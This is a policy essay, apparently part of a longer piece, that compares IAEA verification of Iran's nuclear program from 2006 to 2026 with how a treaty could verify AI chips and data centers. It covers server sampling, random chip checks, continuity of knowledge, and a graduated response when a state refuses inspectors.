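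Suppose the hall holds 8,000 conventional servers that draw about 1 kilowatt each. The draft doesn't restrict these, however suspicious the cooling plant looked from outside. The remaining concern is that the army has mixed in some AI servers. An eight-chip AI server draws roughly 8 to 10 kilowatts, so inspectors could find active ones by measuring the power that goes to each rack. They would have to open servers to find any that the army had switched off and disguised as conventional ones:

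| Disguised AI servers among 8,000 | H100s they contain | Chance of finding one by opening 100 at random | Chance by opening 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| 125 | 1,000 | 80 percent | 99 percent |

Inspectors who check a few hundred servers would probably find a cluster of AI chips large enough to be useful, but they would probably miss one just above the legal limit of 16 chips. They therefore shouldn't certify that the hall is within that limit after opening only a small sample of its servers.

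The case is harder if the supercomputer does use AI chips. El Capitan, the American machine that simulates nuclear weapons, has more than 40,000 AMD chips that can also train AI models. Under the draft, a state would have to declare such a machine whatever it computes, so the army's explanation would not excuse the missing declaration. But it could affect how seriously other states took the violation.

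Inspectors can test whether the explanation is plausible. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Some recent AI chips are slow at 64-bit work, so a weapons laboratory would be unlikely to choose them for its simulations. Baker and colleagues suggest other checks, such as examining the code or the way data moves between chips. If the building does run weapons simulations, the army would have good reason to refuse both. It could instead move the work to conventional processors and put the AI chips under monitoring, which would cost money but keep the code secret.

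### After a clean visit

If inspectors find nothing, they have cleared only that building at the time of the visit. The army could fill the hall with chips the following week, or might already have a cluster at another base. Inspecting more buildings adds assurance only slowly, because the army needs just one uninspected building to hide a cluster.

Inspectors can more easily check where the known chips are. Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is finite, so the more inspectors account for, the less can be hidden. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction.

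Random checks are efficient even when the register is huge. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them to the army base. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random by serial number, they have a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one that is missing. With only 1,000 diverted chips, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. If a chip was missing, they would know something was wrong without having searched any base, though they might still need a challenge inspection to find the diverted chips.

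The owner could try to bring a missing chip back before inspectors arrived, so checks at different sites should happen at short notice and at the same time. An inspectorate could do some checks remotely by sending a chip an encrypted message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one thousandth of a second means that the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. This works only if the chip is connected to a network, which an army may not allow, and if its secret key cannot be copied.

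Random checks can't catch smuggled chips or older ones that nobody registered, so sales records, tips and visits have to cover those.

Inspectors also need an unbroken record of where controlled items are, which they call "continuity of knowledge". Iran removed IAEA cameras in 2022, and the agency later said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuge production. Reinstalling the cameras could not have shown how many centrifuges Iran had made while they were gone. If a state interrupted the monitoring of its chips for several months, inspectors would have to count them all again and trace every chip that had arrived or supposedly broken during the gap.

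## What to do when access is refused

The plan for the army base works only if the army lets inspectors in. If it doesn't, the inspectorate can report the refusal, and other governments have to decide how to respond. With Iran, governments have tried votes, sanctions, negotiated deals and two bombing campaigns since 2006. By early December 2026, the Bushehr power plant was the only nuclear site in Iran that inspectors had visited in months.

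### Sanctions and the 2015 deal

When the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and cooperate with the agency, then imposed sanctions when Iran refused. The council had imposed four rounds of sanctions by 2010. Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013, and inspectors did not regain short-notice visits in that time.

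Access improved only after Iran and the six powers reached an interim deal in November 2013. Iran stopped its most sensitive enrichment and let inspectors into its enrichment plants every day, in return for limited sanctions relief. The JCPOA followed in 2015 and brought back the Additional Protocol.

People still disagree about why Iran agreed. Supporters of pressure credit the American and European sanctions on Iran's oil and banks, which began to hurt badly in 2012. Others point out that the talks moved only after the United States accepted continued, limited enrichment in Iran and Iranians elected Rouhani president. These changes came so close together that nobody can say which mattered most.

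### Board resolutions and retaliation

The United States left the JCPOA in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020, days after assassins killed a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law that threatened to end the extra inspections unless Iran got sanctions relief. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021.

Iran left the IAEA's cameras running for a while but withheld the recordings. Cameras need servicing. In September 2021, Grossi warned the Board that his confidence in the agency's records was declining, in a statement quoted by Crisis Group. Iran agreed that month to let inspectors service the equipment, but then kept the inspectors out of a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, according to The Jerusalem Post. Saboteurs had attacked the workshop in June, and Iran blamed Israel.

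Iran often answered criticism from the Board by cutting cooperation or expanding its program. After a critical resolution in June 2022, it removed the remaining JCPOA cameras. After another in November 2024, it said it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 percent, as Rauf notes. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, Iran announced a new enrichment plant. The main exception was the 2020 resolution on Marivan and Varamin, which led to a negotiated visit within about three months.

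The Board still had reason to speak out. Other governments were watching, and the American ambassador to the IAEA argued in September 2026 that a vote was needed to show that safeguards are not optional. But a resolution that protects the rules elsewhere can lead the country it criticizes to restrict inspectors' access.

### The strikes and the Cairo agreement

Israel attacked Iran the day after the non-compliance finding, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on June 22. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

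On September 9 in Cairo, Grossi and Araghchi, by then Iran's foreign minister, agreed on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities. Iran also promised to report on the bombed sites and the uranium in them, but the agreement set no deadline.

Less than three weeks later, UN sanctions returned. The JCPOA's negotiators had designed this "snapback" to get around vetoes. Once a participant complained, the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used it, and Russia and China couldn't stop them. Iran responded by restricting cooperation again, and in October it told the UN that all nuclear sanctions on it had ended.

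Inspectors still regained some access that autumn. Grossi said on November 19 that they had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The next day, the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand full cooperation from Iran and an account of the uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

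In early February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threat of attack continued. Iran and the United States held indirect talks in Geneva on February 17 and 26, with Grossi present as an adviser. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections a second time.

### The announced return of inspectors

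In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Defense One's *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran had agreed to let inspectors back in, and that Iranian officials denied having agreed. Grossi supported Vance's account, saying in DW's *Can inspectors return to Iran's nuclear sites?* (2026) that the memorandum provides for inspections and that they are "going to happen". Iran's deputy foreign minister replied that inspections should be dealt with in a final agreement, after progress on sanctions.

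Negotiators missed the 60-day deadline for that agreement. On September 9, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was partly about the old dispute over uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). When the council met in October, Grossi asked for access without further delay. China and Russia can veto new sanctions, so observers considered the referral largely symbolic, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

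President Trump said on November 12 that the United States didn't need a deal with Iran, and told Vance to concentrate on domestic issues (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). The next day, the IAEA asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Former American negotiators and European officials said that fighting could resume before diplomacy has a chance (Nakhoul and Irish, *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, 2026).

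### Which measures regained access

| Date | Measure | What happened to access |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | Referral and UN sanctions | Short-notice visits ended and did not resume |
| 2013–2016 | Interim deal and JCPOA | Access reached its highest level |
| June 2020 | Board resolution, then talks | Two sites opened within about three months |
| June 2022 | Board resolution | Iran removed cameras |
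| June 2025 | Non-compliance finding and strikes | All inspections stopped |
| September 2025 | Cairo agreement | Visits resumed at many undamaged sites |
| September 2025 | Return of UN sanctions | Iran restricted cooperation again |
| November 2025 | Board resolution | Iran ended the Cairo agreement |
| February 2026 | Strikes | Inspections stopped, then resumed only at Bushehr |
| June 2026 | Memorandum | Inspectors did not return to the bombed sites |
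| September 2026 | Second referral | No change by early December |

Every gain in the table came from an agreement that gave Iran something in return, even if that was only wording that spared it from conceding a legal point. Penalties without an offer did not open any site, but pressure came before each of the agreements and may have made them possible.

The two sides also disagree about who caused the present blackout. Iran's foreign ministry says the supposed non-compliance stems from the American and Israeli attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). Its ambassador to the IAEA says blaming Iran reverses cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accept that safety concerns affected inspections, but say no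 technical or safety reason prevents inspections now (the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)).

Iran is right that the attacks interrupted the inspections, since the IAEA withdrew its staff. But the attacks can't explain why inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops four years earlier. They also don't explain why Iran has withheld even a written report on its uranium, even though a report doesn't require anyone to enter a damaged building.

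### What inspectors lost with continuity of knowledge

The IAEA has two gaps in its records, and it could repair one better than the other. Schiff (2026), in *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline*, dates the first to 2021, when the agency could no longer monitor Iran's centrifuge production. She cites an estimate that if Iran made 10 percent more centrifuges than it installed at declared sites before May 2025, it would have over 1,300 advanced centrifuges that inspectors have never counted. That would be enough for a small secret plant, which could in theory turn Iran's most enriched uranium into weapons-grade material in under a month.

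The second gap concerns the uranium. When the attacks began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, and it had verified all but 8 kilograms. If enriched further, this could be enough for several bombs. Rauf calculates that it would fit into as few as 16 cylinders, each about a meter long and 12 centimeters across, so it could be trucked away as easily as a few racks of servers. As the attacks began, Iran said it had taken "special measures" to protect its material. Araghchi later said the uranium was under the rubble. Grossi thinks that most of it is still at Isfahan and Natanz but that Iran may have moved some.

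Inspectors could in principle close the second gap by finding every tagged cylinder on their list intact. They have no such list for centrifuges made after 2021. The agency has said it cannot restore the missing records, and Schiff doubts that even a cooperative Iranian government could. The strikes probably destroyed some of the paperwork, and several of the scientists who knew the details are dead.

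Chips would fall into both groups. Those already on a register resemble the cylinders, because after a lockout inspectors could ask to see every serial number and identify the missing chips. Chips made during the lockout resemble the centrifuges. Suppose a country's factories make 50,000 H100-equivalents a month, inspectors are shut out for six months, and the government later underreports production by 10 percent. It would have 30,000 unregistered chips, enough for three halls like the one on the army base. An agreement should therefore protect monitoring at chip factories above almost everything else, including access to any one suspicious building.

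### What the strikes achieved

The argument for bombing starts with the fact that inspections did not stop Iran from accumulating uranium close to weapons grade, even though the IAEA reported accurately every quarter. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Those plants had held more than 20,000 centrifuges. Schiff, who wants inspectors to return, accepts that the strikes set the program back and gave negotiators time.

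The strikes hit the places inspectors knew best and left the uranium unaccounted for. The IAEA had planned to visit Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day Israel attacked. It cancelled the visit and still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Satellite images show regular traffic at the entrance to a nearby tunnel complex where Iran stored enriched uranium. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told Defense One that there was a real risk Iran had diverted centrifuges to a place the agency doesn't know about.

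Bombing also gives states a reason to build deeper underground. American planners reportedly didn't use their largest bunker-busting bomb on the Isfahan tunnels because the lower levels were too deep for it. Iran has been fortifying an uninspected site called Pickaxe Mountain, which is deeper than its bombed plant at Fordow.

Whether the strikes left the world safer therefore depends largely on whether Iran has a working secret plant. The strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program by years if it has no such plant, but they also left inspectors with a much worse chance of finding one than they had in early June 2025.

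A strike on the hall at the army base would do more lasting damage in one respect, because 10,000 advanced chips are hard to replace under export controls. But it could not destroy a trained model that someone had already copied to a drive. It would also destroy evidence. Inspectors would have trouble counting the chips afterward, and the state could say the hall had held weather computers.

### Brundage on the limits of an inspectorate

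The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (2025) as the bombing began. He supports creating an international inspectorate for AI, and thinks computing would be easier to monitor than nuclear technology because so few companies can make advanced chips. The inspectorate would need access to large data centers and a reputation for caring only about the facts. He argues that the IAEA largely had comparable access and a similar reputation, and that few people doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but that this did not prevent war.

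His explanation is that inspectors can only settle disagreements about facts. When countries want the same thing, such as keeping terrorists from building biological weapons with AI, a trusted auditor lets each see that the others are doing their part. But if one country thinks a weapon would make it safer and its neighbors think it would make them less safe, better information doesn't remove the conflict.

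Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. The United States and Israel apparently agreed on how much uranium Iran was enriching but not on whether it had decided to build a bomb. Inspectors are good at measuring enrichment but poor at determining intent. In AI, he expects that tracking the ten largest data centers will be feasible, but that tracking the top thousand, or noticing that a company has switched off an important safety feature, will be much harder.

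Brundage overstates how widely people trusted the IAEA. Iran had called the agency's evidence fabricated for years, so part of the dispute was still about facts, which weakens his example a little. But even if inspectors entered the army's data hall and counted 10,000 chips, the two governments would still have to agree on what to do next. Brundage also thinks the crisis might not have happened if the JCPOA had survived, which suggests that a deal both sides want to keep does more to prevent a crisis than inspections do.

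He also worries that other countries would have too little time to react. The JCPOA's limits were meant to give them that time by keeping Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. He thinks the equivalent period for AI could be hours or less for some changes, though he grants the most dangerous work may take months. The hall on the army base could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in one to three days. Sanctions that take years to take effect might still punish such a violation, but they couldn't prevent it.

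### The draft treaty's answer

Articles XI and XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues cover disputes and enforcement. If a suspected state doesn't clear up the concern within the 36 hours and five days the draft allows for a reply, members can turn to sanctions and, as a last resort, to sabotage or military strikes on the AI project.

The two reply deadlines add up to six and a half days. At the slower rate used earlier, the hall could do more than twice the banned amount of training in that time. This doesn't justify skipping the explanation, but the chips should stop running while diplomats exchange letters.

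The later steps work best against a country other than the United States or China. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by those two to attract nearly every other state, sanction those reluctant to join, and be strong enough to suppress any project outside it. If a small country refused inspectors, both great powers could cut it off from chips within days, and it couldn't play one against the other as Iran has sometimes done. The steps work much less well if the army base is American or Chinese, because the suspect is then one of the coalition's two leaders.

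Scher and colleagues include force because they think superintelligence could kill everyone, including the people who build it. On that view, a government that fears only lost trade might cheat anyway, so the agreement needs to threaten a consequence no government would accept. The threat might also never have to be carried out. People who doubt that superintelligence is so dangerous will find force wildly out of proportion, but even those who agree have to consider what happens if the evidence of cheating is wrong.

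If governments struck only when they were 90 percent sure, there would still be a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten strikes had hit an innocent building. The evidence in the army-base case is weaker. Assuming that one innocent army in ten would also refuse access, the earlier estimate was only a 60 percent chance of a hidden AI data center after a refusal.

The danger of a mistake depends on the target. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but it still fired on Israel and an American base in Qatar in 2025, as Alvira recounts, and closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. A computer hall on one of their bases might process early-warning data or help direct their forces. If a missile destroyed it, the government that owned it couldn't be sure that its nuclear weapons weren't the next target. Covert sabotage is less dramatic but carries a similar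 risk, because an army that finds hostile software in its network may not be able to tell what it was meant to do.

A refusal of access should never by itself justify an attack on a nuclear-armed state, and an agreement between the United States and China would be safer if it said so. A nuclear-armed government that is determined to cheat and willing to bear every other penalty could still cheat, but the experience with Iran gives little reason to think that a clause allowing strikes would prevent this.

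### A graduated response for the army base

The alternative is a series of smaller steps that start quickly and stop as soon as inspectors get in. They should be automatic, since a council on which the suspected state has a veto would never order them. The agreement also has to define a refusal, because Iran insisted in 2020 that its position was not a denial, and an army could stall in the same way. Access could reasonably count as refused if inspectors still can't check the exits six hours after the state receives the request, or can't enter the main hall on day 3. The times below are suggestions.

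| Time after the refusal | Step | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Members presume that the hall is full of undeclared AI chips | Entry, or other convincing proof |
| 12 hours | The army switches off the hall while others check from outside | Entry |
| 3 days | Suppliers stop sending AI chips and chip-making equipment to the country | Entry and an account of any chips found or moved |
| 30 days | Members impose joint penalties | The same, plus extra inspections for a year |

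#### Presumption against the refuser

If a state refuses access, other members would treat the hall as if it held as many AI chips as its power supply could run, which is 10,000 H100s, or newer chips equivalent to about 23,000 H100s. To overturn that presumption, the state would have to prove that the hall held fewer. This would remove the benefit Iran gained from stalling at Parchin, where years of delay left the IAEA unable to prove its case.

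A refusal doesn't prove that a site is hiding a cluster, because armies with legitimate secrets will sometimes refuse too. The inspectorate can make such refusals rarer by offering several ways to comply, such as a single trusted inspector or a test of randomly chosen servers. If these offers cut the share of innocent sites that refuse from one in ten to one in a hundred, the chance that a refusing site was hiding a cluster would rise from 60 to 94 percent, assuming that cheaters always refuse. Even then, a presumption of cheating only settles who has to prove what, so it can justify holding back a shipment of chips but can't establish what is in the building.

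#### Verified power-down

Cutting the site's power stops any training without requiring the army to let foreigners inside. Infrared satellites could confirm that the cooling plant had gone cold, and inspectors at the fence could meter the supply line. In return, the army could get two more weeks to negotiate before the next step. Under the 2013 interim deal, Iran similarly paused its most sensitive enrichment while talks continued.

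An army that has just refused inspectors may also refuse to power down the site, or may be unable to switch off computers that its forces rely on. It could also keep some of the chips running. With newer hardware, a load of 1 megawatt could run about 2,300 H100-equivalents, and satellites might not detect that much heat on a busy base. Under the draft's assumptions, those chips would need about five days to reach the banned amount of training. A hall may also be cold because the chips have been moved elsewhere, so a power-down is worth little unless someone is also checking the exits.

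#### Suspended chip supplies

A halt to chip deliveries would hurt the country's legal AI companies, giving them a reason to press their government to open the suspected data center to inspectors. The halt is also easy to reverse. Schiff recommends tying the first financial relief for Iran to particular steps, such as access to a bombed site, and suppliers could release chips in return for similar steps.

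But a supply cut does nothing about the chips already installed. It would also affect the two countries unequally. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to withhold, and China is building up its own production. If the base were American, China could not cut off Nvidia's chips and would have to withhold something else, such as the rare earths that American manufacturers need. Negotiators would have to agree on an equivalent penalty for each side in advance. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran is also a warning, because inspectors ended up with less access even though the mechanism worked as its designers intended and no veto could stop it.

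#### Collective measures

After a month, the remaining members could add trade sanctions, visa bans and exclusion from shared AI services. These measures would be slow, and they would cost the countries imposing them a great deal if the target were the United States or China. Many governments would look for an excuse not to take part.

The other great power could also suspend some of its own obligations, for instance by running 10,000 of its chips without monitoring until inspectors were let into the hall. That would be proportionate and need nobody's permission. But it would double the amount of unmonitored computing and could easily start a series of retaliations that ended the agreement.

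Whatever response members choose, they should try to keep inspectors in the declared data centers and chip factories throughout the dispute. In Iran, a dispute over a few old sites eventually led to inspectors losing access to the main ones. An agreement can say that a dispute about one building doesn't suspend inspections anywhere else, and that penalties must not include expelling inspectors. But Iran suspended its safeguards agreement even though the agreement doesn't allow suspension, so each side would also need something to lose if inspections ended. The best candidate is the inspectors' reports on its rival's data centers, which a government would stop receiving if it closed its own data centers to inspectors.
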